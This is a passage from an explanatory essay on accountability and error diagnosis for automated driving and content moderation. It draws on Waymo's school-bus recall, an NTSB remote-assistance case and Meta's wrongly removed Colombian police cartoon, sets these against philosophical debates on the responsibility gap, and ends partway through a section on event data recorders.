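# Accountability and error diagnosis in automated driving and content moderation

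## Two kinds of automated decision and what it means to answer for them

Automated driving and content moderation both use software to make decisions that people used to make one at a time. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no driver supervising it. Content moderation enforces a platform's rules on what its users may post, and the large social media companies rely on software to find posts that break the rules and often to delete them. Both kinds of system make mistakes, and accountability and error diagnosis are ways people respond to those mistakes.

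In September 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began driving past stopped school buses in the United States. The cars slowed or stopped for the bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers traced the problem to a software release that had changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The new software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and should get out of its way. No collisions resulted. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

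The moderation case concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user in Colombia posted in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon parodied the national police crest and showed three officers beating a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later, Facebook's software removed the post because it matched an image that a human reviewer had mistakenly added to a store of prohibited pictures. The user appealed and lost. Meta, which owns Facebook, admitted the mistake only after the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took up the case (*Colombian police cartoon*, 2022).

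Each case raises the same three questions: who has to answer for the decision, what went wrong, and how to put it right for both the person affected and the next one. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others. Waymo had diagnosed its fault and updated every affected car by mid-November 2025, but NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the update worked because, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported, most of the incidents came after it. Reviewers at Meta had granted 210 appeals over the cartoon while the image that caused the removals stayed in the store.

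### Accountability, responsibility, liability and diagnosis

The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions. He proposed reserving it for a social relation in which an actor, either a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

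Scholars disagree about that last element. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely providing information because it carries the possibility of consequences. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still obtain redress. The Oversight Board's power is also limited. Its ruling on a single post binds Meta, but its wider recommendations only oblige the company to respond. In the cartoon case, the Board asked Meta 26 questions. Meta answered 24 fully and two in part, and barred the Board from publishing how many copies of the image Meta had removed.

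Under this definition, publishing information does not count as accountability, because no particular forum has to examine what a company publishes. Consulting people beforehand does not count either, because an account covers conduct that has already happened.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) compares Bovens's definition with that of the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, for whom the essential sanction is for failing to give an account rather than for the conduct itself. A company that reported every fault of a dangerous car fully and on time would avoid Lindberg's sanction but could still face consequences for the car under Bovens's definition.

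When accountability includes consequences, the actor must be a person or an organisation. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, write of calling the vehicle itself to account and expect it to supply an intelligible explanation. A vehicle can supply a record, but it has nothing to lose. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds, arguing that because designers should assume that any prediction of a learned model may be wrong, they cannot blame the model when one is.

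Responsibility is the duty that goes with a task or a role, and several people can share it. In RACI, a management scheme that Kacianka describes, any number of people may be responsible for carrying out a task, but exactly one is accountable for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it, and a party can be liable without having been careless. Boch, Hohma and Trauth (2022) explain in *Towards an Accountability Framework for AI* that under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a producer pays for death, injury or property damage caused by a defect in its product, regardless of who was at fault. The directive does not compensate someone whose post has been removed, because it covers neither personality rights nor purely financial loss.

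Error diagnosis means finding which part of a system, or which person or rule around it, produced a wrong decision. An engineer can do this in private without blaming anyone, but accountability depends on it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" in what accountability involves. Knowing that texting at the wheel causes crashes in general is useful to someone designing a car, but Kacianka argues that accountability often needs an exact answer about a single event, such as whether Alice's texting caused this crash.

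One incident shows how separate these four things can be. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

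The agent was responsible for the answer, but other people were responsible for the wording of the question, the picture the agent had to judge from, and the software that acted on the answer. Waymo, a party to the NTSB's investigation, is the one that has to explain what happened. There may be little liability because there was no crash and so no injury to claim for, although passing a stopped school bus is an offence in Texas and could bring a penalty.

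The diagnosis is unfinished. Blaming only the agent could miss other causes, just as the label "pilot error" often covers what Kacianka describes as a complex interplay of crew and machine. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the scene may have been misleading, or drivers on that road may ignore stop arms. This violation would have looked the same from the bus as those behind Waymo's recall, but the known facts suggest it had a different cause. It involved a wrong answer from a human, while the recall violations came from a change in prediction.

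### How a driving system reaches a decision

Most automated driving systems divide the work into stages and run through them many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, produce raw signals. A detection stage, usually a set of neural networks trained on labelled examples, turns these signals into a list of objects with a type, position and speed, such as a stationary bus eight metres ahead with its red lights on. The system also works out the car's own position, which is called localisation. A prediction stage then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. A planning stage chooses a path and speed based on those predictions, the traffic rules and any other aims the designers built in. Finally, a control stage converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

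The stages make it possible to ask where a fault began, but the answer is seldom simple. Waymo's cars did respond to the buses at first, so the problem was not simply a failure to detect them. The company had changed the prediction stage, but the visible error was a bad plan. That plan drew on a feature meant to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, which had been in the software before without producing this behaviour. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method explains the error alone. Waymo's remedy changed the cars' priorities so that staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing now outranks getting out of another vehicle's way.

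Some designs have no separate stages to inspect. Omeiza and colleagues describe a system in which one neural network converts camera images directly into acceleration and changes of course. The network produces no list of detected objects, so an engineer must find another way to infer whether it missed the bus or misjudged it.

The levels of driving automation describe how much of this work the machine does and how much a person still does. SAE International, an engineering association, defines them in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that people in the industry call J3016. The version published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is technically equivalent.

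At Level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both, while the driver has to keep watching the road and step in when needed. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is engaged, and SAE uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels. A Level 3 system may still ask the person to take over, so the driver can look away but cannot go to sleep. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop by itself if something fails, but it works only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. Level 5 would have no such limits, and nobody has built it.

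The level numbers describe how driving is divided between the human and the system. They don't measure how well either performs, and a Level 4 car may drive badly. For accountability, the important step is between Levels 2 and 3. Below that step, a driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes and is the first to be questioned after a crash. Nobody on board a Level 4 taxi has that job. The remote agent in Michigan isn't a driver either, because remote assistance means giving a driverless vehicle information or advice while the system continues to drive. SAE's 2021 revision introduced the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving". The committee's chair, interviewed in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), counted this addition among the revision's more important changes.

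### How a platform reaches a decision

A moderation system can apply several different mechanisms to a post. The simplest is similarity matching, in which software converts an uploaded image into a short string of data called a hash and compares it with the hashes of material the platform has already judged. Meta keeps these hashes in what it calls Media Matching Service banks, each tied to a particular rule or part of one. Staff can set a bank to delete matching content or cover it with a warning. Some banks hold acceptable images so that the software leaves them alone. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2022) explains that a bank can check only new uploads or also scan what is already on the platform, which is how it could remove a post that was sixteen months old.

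Matching software repeats a judgement that somebody has already made about what an image means. That person may not work at Meta. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, pointed out in its comment on the case (CDT, 2022) that Meta also takes part in a database of hashes that companies share through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. CDT could not tell whether Meta's own bank includes those shared hashes or is run separately, and it thought the police cartoon probably did not qualify for the shared database.

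For material that nobody has judged before, platforms use classifiers, which are models that score how likely a post is to belong to a prohibited category. A large language model can do the same job if the platform gives it the rule and the post. In either case, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Platforms often remove posts with very high scores automatically and send those with intermediate scores to human reviewers.

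Setting the threshold involves a tradeoff between two kinds of mistake. A lower threshold catches more violations but also produces more false positives, which are acceptable posts that the system treats as violations. A higher one has the opposite effect. Because acceptable posts are much more common than violations, even a low false positive rate can lead to more wrongful removals than rightful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 break a rule, and that its classifier flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. If the platform removes every flagged post, it will remove 9,000 posts rightly and 9,900 wrongly.

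Human reviewers settle uncertain cases, respond to user reports, and decide which images go into the banks. Meta says two reviewers had to agree before an image was added to the bank that caught the cartoon. If a platform decides that a post breaks its rules, it can remove the post, record a strike against the account, and limit what the owner can do. The user then receives a notice and can usually appeal, which sends the post to a human reviewer.

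Driving has no equivalent of an appeal, because a planning decision takes effect within a fraction of a second and any review comes after the car has moved. Moderation decisions can be appealed, which should make errors easier to find and correct, provided that the result of an appeal gets back to whatever caused the removal. In the cartoon case, the result did not get back that far.

### Who needs to understand a decision

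Different people need different explanations of an automated decision. For driving systems, Omeiza and colleagues divide the audience into three groups: end users, including pedestrians and other people on the road; developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, insurers and accident investigators. They argue that a passenger will be content with a plain reason, while an engineer wants the internal detail. The same holds for moderation, and people's purposes in seeking an explanation vary as much as the level of detail they need.

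| Who | What they need it for | In driving | In moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, driver or reviewer | Acting correctly now | What the system has detected, what it is about to do, and a clear view of the scene | The whole post with its context, the rule at issue, and why the software flagged it |
| Affected person | Contesting the decision or seeking redress | What happened, and which company ran the car | Which post, which rule, whether a person or software decided, and how to appeal |
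| Developer | Reproducing the fault and removing it | Sensor data, the software version, and the output of each stage | The matching bank entry or the score, the threshold, and the rate of successful appeals |
| Investigator | Finding the cause without relying on the company's word | Vehicle records, and evidence from outside the company | The history of reviews, the number of identical removals, and error rates |
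| Court | Deciding whether someone broke a legal duty and what is owed | What caused the injury, and what the company knew or should have known | The law or contract that applied, and whether the company kept to it |

Information that one of these people needs helps the others very little. The Colombian user told the Board they were confused about why the post had been removed. A hash value would not have explained the removal to them, although an engineer could have used it to find the bank entry in minutes. Meta's engineers received an automatic alert about the successful appeals around the time of the removal. A month later the image was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told anyone responsible for reviewing it again.

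Some of these needs also conflict. The textbook chapter notes that a spammer who learns which words a filter looks for will change the words, so a platform has a reason to tell users less than it tells an investigator. It can still name the rule and the post, since that reveals little a spammer could use. The chapter suggests that someone preparing an appeal needs to see what information the system used and what context it lacked, and the platform can show both without revealing the model's internals.

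Legal rights to an explanation do not match the table exactly either. Boch and colleagues note that it is still unsettled who can demand which explanation from whom. The EU's data protection law gives rights to the person whose data a company processes, who is often not the system's user. For instance, a pedestrian filmed by a car's cameras may have a claim to information under that law, but the law concerns personal data and may not cover why the car braked.

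### How the two settings differ

In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025). Between late September and mid-November the company knew of twelve citations that came from the school bus fault. That number is small, but it undercounts the errors, since the first event Waymo traced to the fault brought no citation. One mistaken entry in a bank of images led to 215 appeals and to an unknown number of removals that nobody appealed. Both errors differ from ordinary human mistakes because software repeats a mistake wherever the conditions recur. All 3,067 vehicles in Waymo's recall had the same defect, and every copy of the cartoon was compared with the same bank entry. This repetition is alarming, but it also allows one correction to reach every instance.

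The harms differ in severity. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that the injuries were minor, but such a collision can easily be fatal, and no later ruling can undo it. The cartoon had been viewed three times when Facebook took it down. Meta restored it about a month later and cancelled the strikes and restrictions that had come with the other removals. Even so, a restored post may no longer serve its purpose. The Board stressed that the cartoon criticised the police, and such criticism can lose much of its use if it is missing during the protest it concerns.

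Driving on public roads also leaves evidence that no company controls. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the school district had documented 23 by late January 2026 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). After a wrongful removal, the user may have a copy of the post and a notice, but the match, the bank entry and the reviewers' decisions exist only in the platform's records, so the Board had to ask Meta about them.

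People can also disagree about what counts as an error. The car in Santa Monica hit a child, but it is disputed whether its system made a mistake. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and its own peer-reviewed model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison appears to take the car's approach as given, whereas NHTSA is asking how the car should behave near a school at drop-off time, including how fast it should go, even before a child runs out.

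Waymo also compares itself with human drivers in the school bus cases. It claims to perform better than they do and cites more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (2026). Readers can't judge that claim from the violation totals without knowing how many school buses each group encountered. And passing a stopped school bus is illegal no matter how often people do it.

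In the cartoon case, it was not even clear whether the image broke a rule. Meta first held that it broke the rule on dangerous organisations, then on appeal that it broke a different rule on violence and incitement, and finally that it broke no rule. Five of the 215 appeals over identical copies failed. Any error rate for removals therefore depends on whose reading of the rule is treated as correct. The Board asked Meta to publish the rate at which acceptable content ends up in its banks, but Meta declined, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse readers without more context.

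## Whether responsibility requires knowing how a decision was made

People may agree that a decision was wrong without being able to explain how the software reached it. When a neural network misjudges a bus or a cartoon, an engineer can't trace the mistake to a line of code, because no single line caused it. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about whether this means nobody is to blame for some harms.

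### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has four steps.

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and knew, or could have known, what they were doing.
2. The people who make and use a machine that learns may be unable to control or predict what it does.
3. The machine can't take the blame itself.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

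Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began the debate and named the problem. He starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary objects. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For a more complicated machine, the manufacturer writes a manual describing how it will behave, and the operator takes on both control and responsibility.

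Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. One of his examples is an office tower lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the wait.

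Matthias describes several ways programmers lose control. An engineer can read and correct rules written in symbols, but a neural network stores what it has learned across many connection strengths, so the engineer can only infer its contents by testing it. If the system keeps learning in use, the tests soon go out of date. Such a system also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. An operator also can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or acts faster than they can. Matthias doesn't think giving up these machines is realistic, so he concludes that society has to deal with the responsibility gap.

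Suppose a driver is looking away from the road in a Level 3 car, as the system allows. The car misidentifies a stationary lorry and hits it. The driver was not controlling the car and had no reason to expect this mistake. The engineers trained the detection network on labelled images but could not have predicted that it would misidentify this lorry. On Matthias's argument, it would be unfair to blame either the driver or the engineers for the crash.

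Suppose a policy manager at a platform wrote its rule against threats and chose the classifier's threshold for removing posts. The classifier removes a post in which a journalist quotes a threat in order to report it. The manager never saw the post, and the engineers can't explain its score. But the manager had more control than the driver because the manager chose the threshold. The manager also knew that some removals would be wrong, though not which ones.

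Matthias would not accept that kind of knowledge as enough. He says in a note that a statistic about how well a machine usually works doesn't help to settle who is responsible for an error, because it is no guarantee against errors. This seems to overlook that someone who accepts the removal of one acceptable post in a hundred has chosen a rate of error, and other people can ask for the reasons. Matthias's own example of software that diagnoses lung cancer supports this. He excuses its programmer for the false alarms because the programmer deliberately accepted more of them to avoid missing cancers. The programmer could give that justification for the choice to a forum in Bovens's sense without knowing how the software had read any one slide.

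The argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, and neither of the main cases so far fits that description. Waymo's school bus fault came with a software release that the company's engineers could test beforehand. Facebook removed the Colombian cartoon because a person had added the image to a bank.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, and much of the later criticism depends on separating them. But he allows that a victim can receive money when nobody is at fault. He says that if an engineer on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Society also bears the cost of other accidents through taxes and insurance.

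### Meaningful human control

One reply is that people can design and run autonomous systems so that no responsibility gap arises. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted humans to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control and applied them to self-driving cars as well. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

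Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have called any husky in the snow a wolf. A moderation classifier has the same defect if it reacts to a slur and so removes posts by people complaining that they were called it. Waymo's cars arguably failed this condition too when they moved off to avoid obstructing a school bus, since the law requiring cars to stop for school buses is meant to protect the children getting on and off.

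The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers often illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

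The same person must meet both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect commanders to answer for its use, and commanders who accept that duty but overrate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though somebody has all the necessary technical knowledge. The same thing could happen on a platform if its engineers knew the classifier's error rate but regarded removals as a policy matter, while the policy manager answered for removals but overestimated the classifier's accuracy.

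Tracing therefore requires someone to understand the system's capabilities, but not how it reached each decision. Some writers link control more closely to explanation. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, summarise the philosopher Scott Robbins's argument that explainable systems preserve meaningful human control and so allow others to trace responsibility to designers, users and the people affected. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, call interpretability the basis of such control, because people can intervene effectively only in decisions they understand.

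The claim that responsibility requires knowing how a decision was made is plausible for someone who has to approve or override decisions one at a time, since a reviewer who can't tell why the software flagged a post has little basis for deciding whether to uphold the flag. It is less plausible as a general requirement, because people can blame a drunk driver without knowing which of the driver's reflexes failed.

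Liu and Xu also class content moderation as a moderate-risk task, where software may propose a decision but a person must supervise it. A platform that automatically deletes posts with high scores could meet that standard only if supervision can mean checking samples and error rates instead of every post. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, so the standard could be read either way.

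The two conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging one that already lacks them, but they do imply some duties that people could be blamed for breaching. For instance, a pilot who relies on a collision avoidance system should find out beforehand, or have someone else find out, whether it will let the pilot do the right thing in an emergency. Designers should make that check possible. If the pilot did check and the system failed because of poor engineering, responsibility returns to the engineers.

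### Negligence, deployment and organisations

Sceptics of the gap think ordinary ideas about fault already cover most of these cases. A person is negligent if they expose others to a risk they could have foreseen and reasonably avoided. In *Automated Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft textbook chapter, van Oosterum (2025) applies this standard to the death of Elaine Herzberg. A self-driving Uber test car struck her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she crossed a road where pedestrians were not supposed to cross. The car's software made no allowance for people crossing illegally. Van Oosterum cites a survey in which about 78 per cent of Americans admitted to jaywalking, so Uber could surely have foreseen that someone would. Prosecutors charged the back-up driver, who had not been paying attention, but not Uber. Van Oosterum thinks both were arguably responsible.

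Defenders of the responsibility gap can reply that some harms are unforeseeable. How many there are depends on how precisely somebody has to foresee them, and much of the disagreement is about that precision. Anyone could have predicted that a driving system would sometimes misjudge a school bus, even though nobody could have predicted that a Waymo car would pass a particular bus on a particular morning. Matthias requires knowledge of the specific behaviour, while van Oosterum requires only knowledge of the kind of risk. Matthias's standard seems too demanding, since it would also excuse a careless human driver who didn't know which pedestrian they would hit. Even by that standard, a company has less of an excuse each time a fault recurs.

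Another reply is that people can be responsible for choosing to use the system at all. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't predict or control how it lands, but can't blame the coin either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this example to explain what it means to own a way of deciding, and it fits a company that releases software whose outputs it can't predict. Matthias partly concedes the point in another note, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without advertising its dangers, but he adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. A platform usually has an alternative, such as sending a post to a reviewer or covering it with a warning, although each has drawbacks.

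Outside computing, people also accept responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Van Oosterum points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for a century without knowing how it worked. He uses the example to argue that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine, but it also bears on responsibility, because a doctor who gave aspirin to a patient with a known allergy would still have been at fault.

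Opaque models may not be the main difficulty. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, argue that accountability suffers whenever people delegate work badly, whether or not the software is a black box. They describe an employee who ranks job applicants with software but has never been taught its limits. Her managers want her to use it for every vacancy, and she has no time to do anything else. She can honestly tell a rejected applicant her reasons, but they will explain very little, because her managers made the decisions that mattered and the applicant has no right to an explanation from them.

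The remote agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus may have been in a similar position. Waymo could say how it trained the agent, how clear the picture was, and how long the agent had to answer without explaining a neural network. Those facts might show that responsibility lay mostly with the company's managers.

In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Trystan Goetze notes that a large organisation can spread work so widely that nobody bears more than a small share of the responsibility. Goetze argues that the people who make and run a system should take responsibility for it even when they are not to blame, much as parents do when their child breaks something. They should explain what happened, apologise and put it right. Goetze goes further than the sceptics on explanation, and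 thinks that people should replace a system if they can't explain its decisions.

### How explanations can shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations, which a system or a separate method produces after a decision, could make it harder to hold developers to account. If so, not knowing how a decision was made is only part of the difficulty in assigning responsibility for it.

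One danger is that people will blame the software when they should blame its developers. Lima and colleagues follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that blaming someone means responding to the reasons they acted on. A system that appears to give reasons may also seem to act on reasons, and people may then blame it.

Counterfactual explanations can also unfairly suggest that the people affected by a decision were responsible for it. Such an explanation says what would have led to a different result, for instance that a bank would have granted a loan if the applicant had had more collateral. This suggests that the applicant could have changed the result, even if they had no more collateral to offer and the explanation is useless to them. Similarly, telling a platform user that a lawful post would have stayed up without a certain word could imply that the user was careless, when the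 classifier made the mistake.

Companies decide what these explanations contain, so they could exploit both effects to keep attention away from themselves. Lima and colleagues add that the people operating the software may be blamed in place of its designers, an effect that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Lima and colleagues argue for these effects but do not test them. They cite experiments in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one on bail decisions in which people blamed the software about as much as they blamed human judges. They also cite evidence that people rely too heavily on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trust the explanations too much. Lima and colleagues claim only that adding an explanation may move blame from a company to its software or to the person affected. These findings make that claim credible but don't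 establish that the shift occurs.

The argument for the gap and the account of meaningful human control are also philosophical. Experiments can test some of the factual claims involved, such as whether a supervisor can keep up with a machine, but they cannot settle when blame is fair.

If explanations mislead people, they change who gets blamed without changing who deserves it. Lima and colleagues recognise this but expect public opinion to influence the law. They prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly, though they don't reject explanations, and they want the law to define each party's duties before anything goes wrong. They also recommend keeping records from the decision to commission a system through to any later investigation, so that investigators can review people's actions as well as the model's.

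### Accountability without explanation

Strict liability, or liability without fault, is one way to hold a company to account without asking it to explain individual decisions. Goetze notes that in the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it for software developers, on the model of firms that handle hazardous materials. Criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge and intention, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability needs only a fairly simple kind of causal control. Under a pure version of the rule, an injured pedestrian would have to show that the car caused the injury but not why it failed to stop. Actual product liability law requires more, usually including proof of a defect.

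Van Oosterum objects to this solution on moral grounds. If a company pays without being at fault, the payment implies that it did nothing wrong by releasing the product. Supporters of strict liability answer that having to pay makes companies more careful, but he points out that this is an empirical claim and doesn't restore the missing moral judgement.

An outcome audit evaluates a system by its results. The auditor samples decisions, has independent people judge them again, and works out how often the system was wrong. Niskanen Center's *whither algorithmic accountability* lists error analysis as a possible requirement for algorithms that are both complex and important.

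Such audits work better for some errors than for others. In the previous section's invented example, a platform removed 18,900 posts, 9,900 of them wrongly. An auditor who checked a random 1,000 of those removals would expect to find more than 500 mistakes. But the classifier also missed 1,000 violations among the 981,100 posts it left up, and a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain about one violation. Driving faults can be just as hard to find by sampling, since Waymo's twelve school bus citations were spread over roughly 14 million miles.

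A company can also prove that it followed a rule without revealing the rule. *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), develops this idea. The goal is what a summary of the work, *accountable algorithms* (2016), calls procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation announces a rule in advance and applies it the same way in every case.

The abstract of Kroll's talk in Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms* describes the method as a commit-and-prove protocol. Before making any decisions, the company publishes a commitment, a string of data computed from its rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but the company can't substitute another rule later without being caught. With each decision, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule produced the result and reveals nothing else about the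 rule. A platform could use this protocol to show that it had treated a politician's post like anybody else's, without telling spammers what its filter detects.

The proof does not show whether the rule was a good one. Facebook's software could have passed such a test in the cartoon case, since it treated every copy of the image alike. The human reviewers were inconsistent, rejecting a few appeals and granting the rest. According to a post on the LSE's blog, a computer's decisions can be easier to review than those of a team of bureaucrats, and the cartoon case supports this, at least on consistency. Kroll and colleagues regard procedural regularity as only a starting point. Once investigators know which rule a company actually used, they can ask whether that rule discriminates or breaks the law.

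Zero-knowledge proofs are also harder to produce for learned models than for short written rules. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes such proofs for logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of learned model. The researchers called their work a first step and said they still had to reduce the computation required and extend the method to other models. A proof for the neural networks in a driverless car would be a far larger task.

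### Blame, compensation and prevention

People want accountability for at least three purposes: to assign blame, to compensate whoever was harmed, and to prevent the harm from happening again. The positions above differ in how well they serve each purpose.

| Position | Assigning blame | Compensating | Preventing a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody is to blame if the behaviour was unpredictable | Insurance or public funds can pay | Some errors are unavoidable while a machine learns |
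| Meaningful human control | Falls on a person who could understand the system and their own role in it | Gives no rule for payment | Better design and training before use |
| Negligence and the choice to deploy | Falls on whoever could have foreseen and avoided that kind of harm | The victim must prove fault | Gives companies a reason to take precautions |
| Lima and colleagues | The public may blame the software or the person affected | Developers should pay, since they profit and can usually afford it | Legal duties and records throughout development |
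| Strict liability | Makes no judgement of fault | The victim need only prove harm and its cause | Gives companies a financial reason to find faults |
| Outcome audit | Can show that a company tolerated too many errors | Seldom settles an individual claim | Shows whether errors are becoming rarer |
| Proof of a fixed rule | Can expose a company that departed from its rule | Helps only someone whom the company treated differently | Does nothing about a bad rule |

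Knowing how a decision was made can mean knowing which component, person or rule produced the error, or knowing why a trained model gave a particular output. Whether accountability and error diagnosis require this knowledge depends on which of the two is meant.

Blame seldom requires knowing how a decision was made. It depends mainly on what people knew and what they chose to do, which an investigator can learn from documents and interviews. But when several people may be at fault, the investigator has to find out which part of the process failed, such as whether a remote agent misjudged a clear picture or was given a poor one. Uber was at fault for not designing its car to allow for jaywalkers, but to blame that failure for Herzberg's death, an investigator has to show that a car designed to expect her would have stopped.

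Compensation requires the least knowledge of how a decision was made. Under strict liability, it is enough to connect the harm to the system. A platform can also restore a post without knowing what caused the mistake, as long as someone compares the post with the rule and decides that the removal was wrong. Meta's reviewers granted most of the cartoon appeals this way.

That is also why their decisions did not prevent further removals. To stop them, someone had to discover that an entry in the bank had caused the error and delete that entry. Preventing a repeat without giving up part of the service requires at least this much diagnosis, and the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. Waymo's recall remedy, for instance, would not help a car that had received a wrong answer from a remote agent.

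Neither case required anyone to explain individual connections in a neural network. An error inside a network is harder to diagnose. Engineers can sometimes fix a classifier by retraining it on examples it got wrong and testing whether it improves, without learning why it got them wrong. But if the people retraining the wolf classifier only added more photographs of wolves in snow, its score might rise even though it still relied on snow to identify wolves.

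An operator who can't find the cause of an error can still prevent some errors by limiting what the system does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated vehicles separate lanes if they can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. A company could keep its automated taxis away from schools when children are arriving, and a platform could raise its threshold for automatic removal. All of these restrictions have drawbacks. For example, the taxis can't serve the school at those times, and the platform leaves up more posts that break its rules.

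## How a driving error is recorded and traced to its cause

If nobody can find out why a car went wrong, the fallback is to restrict what it may do. The search for a cause usually starts with the car's records, because there may be no witnesses. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", a case devised at the International Telecommunication Union. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and nobody sees it happen. An investigator has to work out from the car's data what the car detected and which rules it was following.

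### What the recorders store

Most cars carry an event data recorder, a small memory usually in the airbag control unit. It holds the last few seconds of readings and keeps overwriting them until a crash triggers it to save them. The readings include the car's speed, throttle position, whether the brake was on and whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. In the United States, a regulation called Part 563 sets the standard for these recorders. It doesn't require manufacturers to install them, but nearly all new cars have one.

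The original standard for event data recorders, from 2006, required five seconds of readings before a crash, taken twice a second. Research for the US regulator found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvre when a car crashed at an intersection or ran off the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. A car at 45 mph travels about ten metres between readings under the old standard and two metres under the new one.

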